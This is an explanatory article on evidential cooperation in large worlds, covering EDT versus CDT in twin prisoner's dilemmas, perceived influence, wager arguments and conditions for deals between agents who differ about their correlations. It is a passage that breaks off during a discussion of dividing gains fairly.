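# Evidential cooperation in large worlds when agents differ or are unsure about their correlations

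## How cooperation can rest on correlated decisions

In decision theory, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that agents who can neither talk to nor affect one another may still gain by promoting one another's values. This is because each agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents choose. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea as "multiverse-wide superrationality" in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). Simple examples assume that the agents all know, and agree on, how strongly their choices are correlated. This assumption is convenient but probably false for agents who have never met.

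### A dilemma between near-copies

The running example is a small game from Lukas Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* (2023). Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing, and each cares only about their own money. If both pay, each gains $2. If only one pays, the payer loses $1 and the other gains $3. Whatever Bob does, Alice is $1 better off keeping her money, and the same holds for Bob. If both follow this reasoning, they gain nothing instead of $2 each, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

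The reasoning looks less secure if Bob is an exact copy of Alice facing the same choice in the same surroundings. If they decide deterministically, either both pay or neither does. The copy need not be exact. Oesterheld describes near-copies who differ in a forgotten childhood memory or in their skill at basketball, or who read the instructions in a different font. Such differences should not change how someone thinks about the dilemma, so Alice should still expect Bob to do as she does, though not with certainty.

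Two theories of rational choice differ on whether Alice should pay. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Alice's payment has no effect on Bob's, so she uses the same probability q that Bob pays when evaluating each of her options. Paying is then worth 3q − 1 dollars and keeping the money is worth 3q dollars, so keeping it is better by a dollar whatever q is.

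Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on choosing that act. Alice therefore needs two probabilities, p₁ that Bob pays given that she pays, and p₀ that Bob pays given that she does not. Paying is worth 3p₁ − 1 and keeping is worth 3p₀. If Bob is an exact copy of Alice, p₁ is 1 and p₀ is 0, so paying is worth $2 and keeping is worth nothing. An EDT agent therefore cooperates in this case, which is known as the twin prisoner's dilemma.

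*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, treats it as well established that EDT can lead twins to cooperate. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the twins are right to do so, mostly through Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone and leave a smaller prize behind. CDT says to take both the box and the smaller prize. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers sided with CDT and about 20% against it.

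The dispute is unresolved. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT's answer in the prisoner's dilemma. But the two players in its example know little about each other's decision process, so even an evidential reasoner in their place might not find her own choice very informative about the other's. The verdict therefore bears less directly on near-copies. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a guide to common objections, collects the main complaints against CDT. One is that people who take one box get richer on average, even by the causal theorist's own reckoning. Another is a case due to Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in which a buyer who follows CDT will pay 20 cents on Monday to avoid an offer that he could decline on Tuesday. ECL needs some theory on which Alice has reason to cooperate with a near-copy. EDT is the clearest candidate, though Oesterheld means his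 argument to work for several others.

### Perceived influence

Few counterparts are copies, so it matters how much evidence one choice gives about another. Subtracting the value of keeping from the value of paying leaves

3(p₁ − p₀) − 1.

Only the gap between the two probabilities counts. Finnveden writes this gap as c_AB, and "perceived influence" is a convenient name for it. To define it beyond this one game takes the notion of a deal: a joint policy that assigns an action to each agent, which they follow without communication or enforcement. Here the deal is that both pay. Then

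c_AB = P(Bob follows the deal | Alice follows it) − P(Bob follows the deal | Alice does not).

Both probabilities are Alice's estimates. Bob has his own figure, c_BA, for how much more likely Alice is to follow the deal if he does. The word "influence" is a little misleading, because neither agent's choice causally affects the other's.

Suppose that both figures are 0.5. Each player then expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 from following the deal, so both should pay. The break-even point is an influence of one third. The 50 cents is Alice's gain over not paying, and it can stay the same while the total she expects to take home varies. If she thinks Bob will pay with probability 0.9 if she pays and 0.4 if she doesn't, she expects $1.70 from paying and $1.20 from not paying. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0, she expects 50 cents from paying and nothing from not paying.

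Alice can therefore be confident that Bob will pay without having any influence over his decision. If she is 95% sure that he will pay whatever she does, c_AB is zero and EDT recommends that she keep her dollar. In a related example from Oesterheld, a postal worker who can predict how people will play a twenty-person dilemma tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. If she trusts him, she learns almost nothing more about their decisions from her own, so she has little evidential reason to cooperate. (Oesterheld thinks she might still have reason to cooperate if she would have committed herself to it before hearing the prediction.) Perceived influence therefore depends on what an agent knows as well as on how alike the agents are. Finnveden notes that c_AB and c_BA can differ because Alice and Bob may have different information.

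A standard objection to letting this sort of evidence guide action uses a case in which smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because an inherited condition tends to cause both. Smoking would then be evidence of cancer without causing it, and EDT seems to advise a person who enjoys smoking to abstain, which most people find absurd. The usual reply is that the condition leads people to smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, so a person who has already noticed the desire learns nothing more about her health from acting on it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, quoted in the guide to objections, concludes that EDT depends on an agent's conditional credences, meaning how strongly she believes one thing given another, and that statistical frequencies matter only insofar as they inform those credences.

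In the dilemma, too, Alice can't calculate c_AB from a record of past play. Oesterheld observes that if two similar agents made the same decision over and over, the data would show no correlation, because neither agent's choice would ever vary. Alice therefore has to judge c_AB herself, which leaves a lot of room for doubt.

### From one dilemma to a large universe

In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality. He compared the players' task to long division, where pupils work out 507 divided by 13 rather than choose the answer, and all get the same result if they reason correctly. Oesterheld adapts Hofstadter's experiment into a game for twenty people. Each can reply "C", which gives every other player $2, or "D", which gives the sender $5. If all reply "C", each receives $38, and if all reply "D", each receives $5. A player who replies "D" when everyone else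 replies "C" receives $43, the highest possible payoff.

With so many players, the correlations between them can be weak. If replying "C" raises each of the other 19 players' probability of doing so by c, it gains an expected 38c dollars and costs 5 dollars. Cooperation pays when c exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13, well below the one third that Alice and Bob needed.

Oesterheld thinks this rarely matters much on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about how others will behave than their own choices. ECL adds the hypothesis that the universe, or a multiverse, is vast and contains a great many agents we can never contact. Most of them may never think about superrationality, and it does not matter if 99.99% are uncorrelated with us. If our decision to cooperate raises our estimate of the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, we should expect ten million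 more of them to cooperate.

That sum is reassuring only if the 1% chances of influencing each agent are more or less independent, in which case influencing about ten million agents is nearly certain. The expected number is the same if there is instead a 1% chance of influencing all billion agents together and a 99% chance of influencing none. The guide to objections calls this second interpretation an unlikely view for anyone who is not already very confident in CDT.

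ECL requires many agents who reason alike, want different things, and care about what happens in places they cannot reach. Their goals must differ because a distant near-copy who wants exactly what Alice wants is already pursuing it, so the two have nothing to trade. In Oesterheld's example, one agent wants only to reduce suffering but lives where little suffering is left. She can add 1 unit to her own goal, or 100 units to the goals of agents elsewhere who value such things as art and happiness. In another place, an art lover has run out of ways to make her world more interesting but could easily relieve the suffering there. If the two reason similarly enough, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other helps, and both goals are better served than if each agent had pursued only her own.

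The two women face different pairs of buttons, so it is less obvious which of their actions correspond. Finnveden therefore treats the choice of a procedure as the action. Each woman can either look for a joint policy that benefits everyone who follows it and then do her part, or pursue her own values regardless. Described this abstractly, the choice looks much the same for both women.

A serious question is how often agents with different values reason similarly. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that hosted some of the early work, published a summary, *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, which assumes that an agent's values cannot be inferred from how it reasons. It partly supports this by observing that people with the same values often disagree about decision theory, and that people who agree about decision theory often have different values. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential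 Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts this assumption. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. That would weaken the case for cooperating, because evidence that agents who share one's values will make sacrifices for others counts against it.

### Three kinds of uncertainty about correlation

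The discussion so far assumes that Alice has a value for c_AB and that Bob knows it. "Uncertainty about correlations" can refer to any of three ways this assumption can fail.

Alice may be unsure of her influence because she cannot tell whether Bob reasons almost exactly as she does or only uses the same words. She then has several candidate values for c_AB and must decide how to use them.

Alice and Bob may have different estimates of their correlation, each definite and known to the other. If hers is 0.5 and his is 0.3, she still expects to gain 50 cents from the deal in which both pay, but he expects 0.3 × 3 − 1, a loss of 10 cents, so he will not follow it. A deal with unequal payments might suit them both, depending on the two estimates and how much each can do for the other.

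Or Alice and Bob may not know each other's estimates. Both estimates could be 0.5, so that the equal deal would benefit them both, while Alice thinks Bob's could well be 0.3. She would then find it hard to guess what terms he would consider fair. Her uncertainty also affects c_AB, her estimate of her influence on whether Bob follows a particular deal. If his own estimate is too low for that deal to be worthwhile for him, he will probably refuse it whatever she does. The more likely she thinks this is, the lower her c_AB should be.

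These three problems can occur separately. Two agents can be equally unsure and know it, or they can differ openly without either having any doubts. In practice, all three are likely to occur together.

Existing models mostly set aside differences in agents' priors. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) allows agents to be uncertain about whom they face, but it gives them a common prior. They all start from the same probability distribution and update it on their own information, so their estimates can differ only if they have seen different things. Treutlein names relaxing this assumption as an important task for future work.

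When Finnveden extends the game to large populations, he makes the stronger assumption that all agents with the same values are in the same situation, including how much influence they believe they have, and that all of this is common knowledge. He is "optimistic that some substantial variation and uncertainty wouldn't ruin the opportunities for cooperation", though they would complicate the analysis and make fair deals harder to find. He gives no proof or worked case to support this. One of the open problems he lists for his own proposal is whether it still works when everyone is making wild guesses about everyone else's beliefs.

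His remark claims both that some deal benefits both sides by their own estimates and that they can work out which deal it is. The first claim could be true without the second. Ordinary bargainers who don't know which deal to choose can make offers and see how the other side responds. Alice and Bob can't do this, because each makes only one decision and never learns what the other chose.

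## One agent unsure how far its choice is evidence about others

Suppose Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to be nearly a copy of her or a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with hers. Her influence on him is 1 if he is a near-copy and 0 if he is a stranger. Bob can still give her $3, and paying still costs her $1.

### Why the average is enough in a linear deal

If Bob is a near-copy, Alice is $2 better off paying. If he is a stranger, his chance of paying is the same whether or not she pays, so paying loses her $1. The average is a gain of 50 cents, which is what she would expect if she were certain that her influence was 0.5.

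This holds for any spread of values. Her gain from following the deal is 3c − 1, where c is her influence. This is linear in c, so its average over several values of c equals its value at their average. In a larger group, where n other agents can each benefit her by b and she gives up k by following the deal, her gain is nbc − k, which is also linear in c. So only her average influence matters in a yes-or-no deal of this kind.

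Treutlein gets a similar result by dividing the other agents into those who share the reasoner's decision procedure and those whose choices are independent of hers. The independent agents don't affect how her options compare. Doubt about similarity therefore only reduces the weight she gives to what others might do for her, and Treutlein's model already includes such weights.

This holds only if Alice's choice is not itself evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose she thinks that either 90% or 10% of people pay in such games, with equal probability, and that Bob's choice is independent of hers under each hypothesis. Her influence is then zero under both. But her paying is evidence that paying is common, so if she pays, her probability that Bob pays rises to 0.82. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.18. EDT uses the difference, 0.64, as her overall influence.

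### When the spread matters

With Bob as the only other player, even a risk-averse Alice can ignore the spread. He either pays or doesn't, so p₁ and p₀ fully determine her chances of each outcome. With more players, uncertainty about influence also affects how likely the others are to cooperate together, which can matter a great deal.

In the twenty-person game, each player can either give every other player $2 or take $5 for herself. Suppose nobody else cooperates unless Alice does. If her influence on each player is known to be 0.5, and they decide independently of one another, she can expect about $19 from cooperating, with less than a one in a thousand chance of getting under $5. If her influence on all of them is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, she still expects $19, but she gets either $38 or nothing. If Alice badly needs $5, she should cooperate in the first case and take the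 guaranteed $5 in the second. If she needs $30, however, she is better off with the uncertain influence, which gives her a 50% chance of getting it instead of about 1%.

Diminishing returns have the same effect as risk aversion, provided they apply to the total that all agents produce. Treutlein mostly assumes that an agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each of the others. This assumption suits a utilitarian who adds up welfare across the universe. It excludes people who value a good less the more of it exists elsewhere, and people who care about average happiness. For them, knowing that their influence is 0.5 may well lead to a different choice than an even chance that it is 0 or 1.

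The average can also mislead if influence varies with the stakes. Say that Bob can give Alice either $1 or $5, with equal probability, and that her influence is 1 in one case and 0 in the other. Her average influence is 0.5 and his average gift is $3, so she might expect to gain 50 cents. But if she has influence only over the Bob who can give $1, she should expect to lose 50 cents by paying. If she has it only over the Bob who can give $5, she should expect to gain $1.50. Differences in the number of partners work in the same way: an influence of 0.9 over ten agents is worth less than an influence of 0.1 over a thousand. What Alice needs is an average weighted by how much is at stake in each case. (The spread would also matter if she could learn her influence before choosing, since she could then pay only if it was high.)

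### The evidentialist's wager

So far Alice has been certain that EDT is correct. Suppose instead that she gives it a probability w and gives the rest to CDT, which values paying at a loss of $1 whatever her influence is. If she weights the two verdicts by their probabilities, paying gains her

w(3c − 1) − (1 − w) = 3wc − 1.

Her doubt about decision theory therefore has the same effect as doubt about her influence, with her confidence in CDT treated as confidence that her influence is zero. If c is 0.5, she should cooperate only if she is more than two-thirds confident in EDT. With enough other agents, she should cooperate even if she is much less confident.

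In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that altruists are usually in that position. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box may hold ten doses of a cure for a fatal disease, the other box holds one dose, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking only the closed box saves 8.8 more lives in expectation according to EDT, while taking both saves one more according to CDT. An altruist with only 1% credence in EDT would take both boxes, because 1% of 8.8 is much less than 99% of 1.

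If other people face the same problem, CDT's stakes don't change, because the altruist has no effect on what they do, but EDT's stakes grow with every correlated person. If taking one box raises each person's probability of doing the same by one percentage point, each adds 0.088 lives, and 1,025 of them bring the total to 99 lives. At 1% credence in EDT, that is enough to match CDT. The authors consider these numbers conservative, given estimates that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

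The argument works only if it is rational to hedge between decision theories. To support hedging, MacAskill and colleagues describe a case in which taking both boxes gains only a stick of gum according to CDT, but puts a million lives at risk according to EDT. Leaving the gum seems right even to many people who lean towards CDT. If the stakes are reversed, so that only gum is at stake according to EDT and a million lives are at stake according to CDT, taking both boxes seems right. Always following the more probable theory cannot explain both judgements. MacAskill and colleagues concede that hedging has unsolved problems. For example, a rule for weighing decision theories is itself a sort of decision theory, which one might also doubt, and so on without end.

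The wager also requires the stakes to be comparable between the two theories. The paper argues that EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good it is to save a life, so both should use the same values. This seems right for an altruist whose values are already settled. Infinite universes are harder, because the total number of lives may be infinite whatever she does. The wager still works if she compares the expected value of her options in larger and larger regions around her, but that method sometimes conflicts with the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

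### Treutlein's wager for ECL

The altruist in that argument values the lives that other people save by acting as she does. In ECL, the others have different values, and they help her only if they keep to a deal. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) applies wager reasoning to this case, using a simple model whose variables are the correlations, the gains from trade and the number of cooperators.

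If Alice has credence w in EDT, her gain becomes wnbc − k, so the expected benefit grows in proportion to the number of possible partners, n. Suppose a billion possible partners could each give her $3, her influence on each is one in a million, and she has 1% credence in EDT. The expected benefit is still $30, against a cost of $1. ECL can therefore matter even if her credence in EDT and her influence are both low, as long as neither is zero and there are enough partners.

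But a larger universe probably also contains more agents who share Alice's values, and what they give up counts against cooperating. Multiplying the number of agents of each kind by a thousand multiplies this loss as well as the benefit. The wager is therefore a good argument that correlations should dominate the decision if they matter at all, but it doesn't show that they favour cooperation.

### Influence of unknown sign

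They could even favour the opposite. Suppose that Bob pays with probability 0.2 if Alice pays and 0.8 if she doesn't. Her influence is then −0.6, and paying makes her $2.80 worse off in expectation. If her influence were +0.6, paying would make her $0.80 better off. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her average influence is zero and she expects to lose $1 by paying. She should pay only if she is at least 78% confident that the sign is positive. In the twenty-person game she needs 61% confidence, and with very many partners she needs only noticeably more than 50%.

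MacAskill and colleagues discuss this threat to their wager. If as many people tended to do the opposite of what the altruist does as tended to do the same, the extra stakes for EDT would cancel out. They reply that such an even balance would be a striking coincidence. If most people did the opposite, EDT would tell her to take both boxes, and the stakes for EDT would still be high.

This reply is too quick, because expected value depends on her beliefs about the balance. A coin tossed 1,001 times cannot land heads and tails equally often, but before the tosses the expected difference is zero. Similarly, an altruist with no idea which group is larger gets no overall evidence from her choice, even if one group is much larger.

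A critic can also make this objection about values. In one of the paper's cases, an altruist has an evil twin who always chooses as she does but gives his winnings to a charity that undoes her work. His prizes are half the size of hers, so under EDT he halves what is at stake in her choice. If she had many such twins with larger stakes, EDT would recommend the opposite choice. The critic can argue that she should expect as many evil twins as good ones. Competition may favour agents who make decisions well, but good decision-making seems compatible with almost any goal, and future digital minds might want nearly anything.

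One response is that she should then investigate which kind of twin is more common, because her choice depends on the answer. However, her twins will investigate too. If 60% of them are good, the good twins will learn that they are in the majority and the evil twins that they are in the minority. Since they now have different information, a good twin's choice is no longer strong evidence about an evil twin's. Each twin is then correlated mainly with agents who share its values, and so has reason to take one box. This requires very close correlation and reliable research, since a twin who draws the wrong conclusion may still be correlated with twins of the other kind. It also does little to help ECL, because agents correlated only with those who share their values have nobody to trade with.

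A simpler response is to deny that the odds are even. The altruist knows that at least one agent, herself, has her values and her way of deciding, though how much an EDT agent may infer from this is disputed. Evolution might also lead many species to prefer happiness to suffering. And agents who decide as she does might tend to share her values. This last possibility strengthens the original wager but weakens the case for ECL because, as DiGiovanni argues, Alice would be less correlated with the agents she hopes to trade with.

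The dispute therefore turns on whether her beliefs about the sign really are balanced, once she has weighted each possibility by the number of agents and the stakes. For opposed values it is hard to say. ECL is less exposed to that form of the objection, since Alice is looking for deals that benefit everyone who follows them, and an agent with different goals who keeps to such a deal is doing her good. (It isn't wholly safe. Her cooperation may also be evidence that other agents are cooperating with each other, and Treutlein shows that this can leave a third party worse off than if nobody had cooperated.)

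The greater danger for ECL is agents who are less likely to cooperate if Alice does. Treutlein allows that agents who don't share Alice's decision procedure might behave this way. But most agents can't easily be negatively correlated with most others, because when there are only two options, at least two of any three agents must choose the same one. Suppose the twenty players belong to two camps that always do the opposite of each other, and Alice thinks she is equally likely to be any of the twenty. If the camps are equal, her cooperation means one fewer cooperator among the others. If one camp has fifteen players and the other has five, she is probably in the larger one, and her cooperation means four more cooperators among the others on average. However the players are divided, the expected loss is never more than one cooperator.

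So when there are many other agents, equal odds of +0.6 and −0.6 look hard to justify unless Alice has a particular reason to think she is unusual. Her average influence is more likely to be positive, though it could be very small.

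## Two agents who differ over how much influence they have

Alice can average over her own doubts because her decision depends only on her own beliefs. But a deal also needs Bob, who decides by his own estimate of his influence on her. The prospects for a deal depend on the product of their two estimates. If Alice estimates her influence on Bob at 0.8 and he estimates his on her at 0.2, the product is 0.16, so their prospects are worse than if both estimates were 0.5, which would give 0.25.

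### A transfer that Bob can adjust

In Finnveden's asymmetric version of the dilemma, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any sum to Alice, dollar for dollar. A deal now has to specify the amount Bob sends, x. Suppose each agent knows the other's estimate.

If Alice follows the deal, she gives up $1 and becomes more confident, by c_AB, that Bob will send her x. Her expected gain over doing nothing is c_AB·x − 1. Bob gives up x and becomes more confident, by c_BA, that he will receive $5, so his expected gain is 5c_BA − x. Both gain if

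1/c_AB < x < 5c_BA.

When both influences are 0.5, x can be anything between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests about $2.33, which gives Alice and Bob an expected gain of 17 cents each, though which sum is fair is a separate problem. The more influence Alice thinks she has, the less she needs Bob to send, so her estimate sets the bottom of the range. Bob's estimate sets the top, because he is willing to send more if he thinks he has more influence.

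### The product condition

More generally, suppose that Alice loses l_A by doing her part of a deal and Bob gains g_B from it, while Bob loses l_B by doing his part and Alice gains g_A from it. By the same reasoning, Alice expects to gain from the deal if c_AB·g_A > l_A, and Bob expects to gain if c_BA·g_B > l_B.

Now let Bob scale his part up or down by any positive factor k, so that he gives up k·l_B and Alice receives k·g_A. Alice then gains if

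k > l_A / (c_AB·g_A),

and Bob gains if

k < c_BA·g_B / l_B.

Some value of k satisfies both conditions exactly when Alice's lower limit is below Bob's upper limit. Dividing the upper limit by the lower one turns this into Finnveden's condition for two agents:

c_AB × c_BA × (g_B / l_A) × (g_A / l_B) > 1.

The last two factors are the agents' leverages. An agent's leverage is the benefit it can give the other divided by what it costs to give. In the game above, Alice's leverage is 5 and Bob's is 1, so a deal exists if the product of their influences is more than one fifth. The left-hand side equals the highest transfer Bob would accept divided by the lowest Alice would accept, so it also measures how much room they have to agree. When both influences are 0.5, these transfers are $2.50 and $2, and the left-hand side is 1.25.

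It does not matter which agent can scale their part. If Alice scales hers instead, g_B and l_A change in proportion, so their ratio stays the same. The units each agent uses for gains and losses do not matter either. If we measure Alice's in cents rather than dollars, g_A and l_A both become a hundred times larger, which changes each leverage but not their product. So if Alice wants artworks and Bob wants less suffering, nobody has to decide how many artworks are worth how much suffering.

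The condition has three limits. Both influences must be positive. Two negative influences can also have a large product, but an agent with negative influence expects to lose from any such deal. The agent who adjusts must also have enough to give. If c_AB is 0.3, Alice needs more than $3.33 from Bob, so no deal is possible if he has only $3, whatever the product is. Finally, costs and benefits must change in proportion. If each extra dollar from Bob does Alice less good than the last, his leverage falls as he sends more, so a single figure no longer describes it.

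### Equal averages and equal products

Here is what different pairs of estimates imply for the $1-for-$5 game:

| c_AB | c_BA | Influences × leverages | Alice needs more than | Bob will send less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.35 | $1.11 | $1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.35 | $3.33 | $4.50 |

The average influence is 0.5 in both of the first two rows, but only the first allows a deal. In the second, Alice would accept much less than before, but Bob has lowered his limit by even more, leaving them 25 cents apart. For any given average, the product of the two estimates is largest when they are equal. If the average is 0.5, a deal in this game is still possible with a gap of up to about 0.45 between the estimates, such as 0.72 and 0.28.

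One agent's confidence can therefore make up for the other's doubt only to some extent. Since Alice's influence can't exceed 1, she always needs at least a dollar from Bob. If his influence is below 0.2, he won't send that much, even if she is certain that their choices match.

The last two rows have the same product, so the range is equally wide in proportion, but the terms are very different. If Alice is the more confident of the two, Bob sends her less than $1.50. If he is the more confident, he sends her more than $3.33. An agent with a high estimate of their own influence will accept worse terms, since following the deal seems to them to buy more. A low estimate thus tends to win better terms, until it is so low that no deal is left. (Alice and Bob can't exploit this by pretending to be doubtful, because they never communicate.)

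### Deals with fixed terms

The product condition requires that someone can adjust the terms. An online *Appendix* about uncertain links between decisions considers prisoner's dilemmas with fixed, symmetric payoffs. In its model, Alice has credence e that her decision and Bob's are "entangled", meaning they must match. If they are not, Bob cooperates with probability r whatever she does. This is like her earlier doubt about whether Bob was a near-copy or a stranger, so her perceived influence is e.

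In the first example, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $4 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. This is the original $1-for-$3 dilemma with a dollar added to every payoff, so the break-even point for e is again one third. Bob's own estimate must also exceed one third, so when the terms are fixed, whether the deal works depends on the lower of the two estimates.

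When Alice's estimate was 0.5 and Bob's was 0.3, the fixed deal failed because Bob expected to lose 10 cents by paying. If he can adjust his payment, a deal is possible again, because each has a leverage of 3 and 0.5 × 0.3 × 9 is 1.35, which is greater than 1. Suppose that Alice's payment stays the same and Bob's is still tripled on its way to her. She expects to gain if he pays more than 67 cents, and he expects to gain if he pays less than 90 cents. At 80 cents, she expects to gain 20 cents and he expects to gain 10. Any two agents who would accept the fixed deal satisfy the product condition, but this case shows that agents can satisfy the condition without both accepting the fixed deal.

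The second example in the *Appendix* raises a lone defector's payoff from 4 to 5. By defecting, Alice now gains 2 if Bob cooperates but only 1 if he defects. Her choice therefore depends on r, the probability that he cooperates if his decision is independent of hers. The threshold for her influence, e, becomes (1 + r)/(3 + r), which ranges from one third to one half. If her influence is 0.4, she should cooperate only if r is below one third. So two agents with the same influence can make opposite choices if they expect different amounts of cooperation from people whose decisions are independent of theirs.

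This complication disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two players. The threshold is then the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit of the other player's cooperation, and does not depend on r. The proof, which Treutlein helped with, is informal. Finnveden's condition also requires payoffs of this kind, because it uses one influence, one cost and one benefit for each agent.

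Influence may also depend on what the agents are inclined to do. *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* informally sketches a theory in which each player chooses a probability of cooperating and has a rule for how much the other's probability changes when their own does. In one example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Alice thinks her influence is one minus the square of the difference between the two probabilities, while Bob thinks his is one minus the difference. Both think they have full influence if the probabilities are equal, but as the difference grows, Bob's estimate of his influence falls faster at first.

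An outcome is an equilibrium if neither player, judging by their own rule, would do better by slightly changing their probability of cooperating. There are three equilibria. In the first, both players cooperate for certain. In the second, Alice cooperates for certain and Bob cooperates half the time. In the third, Alice cooperates about 71% of the time and Bob never does, which leaves her worse off than if both had defected. So when players have identical options and payoffs, a difference in how they estimate influence alone can produce very unequal results.

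However, the last of these equilibria doesn't seem credible. Alice won't lower her probability of cooperating, because she thinks that Bob would then lower his, but his is already zero. The general proof that such equilibria exist is also only a sketch, which its author had not checked.

### Unequal influence without disagreement

If Alice says 0.9 and Bob says 0.3, both can be right, because c_AB and c_BA are different quantities. Agents with different information can have unequal influence, and Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that neither of them need have made a mistake.

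The two agents' influences can be unequal even if they have exactly the same beliefs. Treutlein represents agents' beliefs by a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions. In one of his examples, this is a single two-by-two table of probabilities for the actions of two types of agent. The chance that the second type cooperates given that the first does can differ from the chance that the first cooperates given that the second does, because one is calculated from a row of the table and the other from a column.

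The size of the gap follows from elementary probability, though the calculation below is not Treutlein's. Let p be the probability that Alice follows the deal, q the probability that Bob does, and m the probability that both do. Then

c_AB = m/p − (q − m)/(1 − p) = (m − pq) / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator is the covariance of the two choices, which is the amount by which the probability that both follow the deal exceeds what it would be if the choices were independent. The denominator is the variance of Alice's choice, which is largest when p is one half and shrinks as her choice becomes more predictable. By the same steps,

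c_BA = (m − pq) / (q(1 − q)).

Each agent's influence is the covariance of the two agents' choices divided by the variance of that agent's own choice. The covariance is the same for both agents, but the variances can differ, so one agent can have more influence than the other.

Suppose both agree that Alice will follow the deal with probability 0.5, that Bob will do so with probability 0.1, and that the covariance is 0.04. The joint probabilities are then:

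| | Bob follows | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice follows | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Alice does not | 0.01 | 0.49 |

If Alice follows the deal, the probability that Bob does too is 0.18, and if she doesn't, it is 0.02. Her influence is the difference, 0.16. If Bob follows the deal, the probability that Alice does too is 0.90, and if he doesn't, it is about 0.46, so his influence is about 0.44. Bob's cooperation would be surprising, and a surprising event can be strong evidence. Alice's cooperation would be less surprising, and Bob would probably still not cooperate if she did.

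Multiplying the two influences gives the squared covariance divided by both variances, which is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient. In this example the coefficient is about 0.27 and its square is about 0.07. For agents who share one distribution, the product condition therefore becomes

(correlation coefficient)² × (product of leverages) > 1.

In the $1-for-$5 game, a deal requires a coefficient above about 0.45, so the agents in the table have no deal. If Alice's dollar gave Bob $15 instead of $5, a deal would exist, with Bob sending between $6.25 and $6.67. For given leverages, the coefficient determines whether a deal exists, while the predictability of each agent's choice affects only the terms.

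This also means that a difference in influence alone never shows that two agents disagree, because any two values strictly between 0 and 1 can come from a shared distribution. For example, Alice and Bob would have influences of 0.8 and 0.2, the pair that ruled out a deal earlier, if they agreed that she was about 95% likely to follow the deal, that he would follow it with probability 0.8 if she did, and that he would never follow it if she did not. To find out whether they disagree, we would also have to ask Alice what she thinks Bob's influence is. If they share a distribution, her answer will match his own estimate.

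The shared distribution has to describe their beliefs before either has decided. As Alice becomes surer that she will pay, Bob's choice gives her less evidence about her own. If she used her new beliefs to calculate his influence, she would conclude it was close to zero. But Bob doesn't know what she has decided, so his own estimate doesn't change, and he will act on that estimate.

### When the estimates conflict

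Agents can also disagree about how much influence they have. *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, the post to which the *Appendix* belongs, describes two players, John and Arif, who both follow EDT. John believes their decisions are entangled. Arif thinks this would also require them to form their beliefs in similar ways and to have seen compatible evidence, and he doubts that they meet both requirements. If he puts his influence at zero, the product is also zero, and no amount of leverage can produce a deal.

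John's own estimate is then hard to maintain. If he knows what Arif thinks, he should expect Arif to defect whatever John does, so John has no influence either. Finnveden's definitions avoid this problem because they concern a deal that both agents regard as fair and beneficial. Given the two influences, the product condition determines whether there are terms on which both agents expect to gain.

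They may be wrong to expect this, but one commenter on the post argues that only their beliefs matter. On this view, Alice and Bob should cooperate if they have the same beliefs, including the belief that they decide in the same way, even if they reached those beliefs by completely different routes. The post's author replies that the belief that they decide in the same way may be false, since Bob might cooperate whatever Alice does. The two positions are compatible, because the author accepts that Alice should cooperate given what she believes. The product condition also concerns what agents should do given their beliefs, so agents who badly overestimate their influence can easily satisfy it.

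Such a mistake does less damage if both agents make it. Suppose Alice and Bob each put their influence at 0.5 when their choices are really independent, so they agree in effect on a transfer of $2.33 from Bob to Alice. After Alice pays her dollar, her net gain is $1.33 and Bob's is $2.67. Each could have done better by keeping their money, but both are better off than if neither had paid. If only Alice makes the mistake, and wrongly thinks Bob shares her estimate, she pays a dollar and gets nothing back.

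## Agreeing on fair terms when the other side's estimate is unknown

In the game where Alice pays $1 to give Bob $5, and both influences are 0.5, any transfer from Bob between $2 and $2.50 leaves both expecting to gain. But they have to settle on one of these sums without talking. This is hard even if each knows the other's estimate, and harder if Bob has to guess Alice's.

### Ways to divide the gain

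If Bob sends x, Alice expects to gain 0.5x − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − x. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which makes these gains equal. But the result of this rule depends on the units. If we counted Alice's gains in cents and Bob's in dollars, the two numbers would be equal at about $2.01. Two people who both want dollars can easily avoid this mistake, but an agent who wants artworks and an agent who wants less suffering have no common unit, so "equal gains" has no clear meaning for them.

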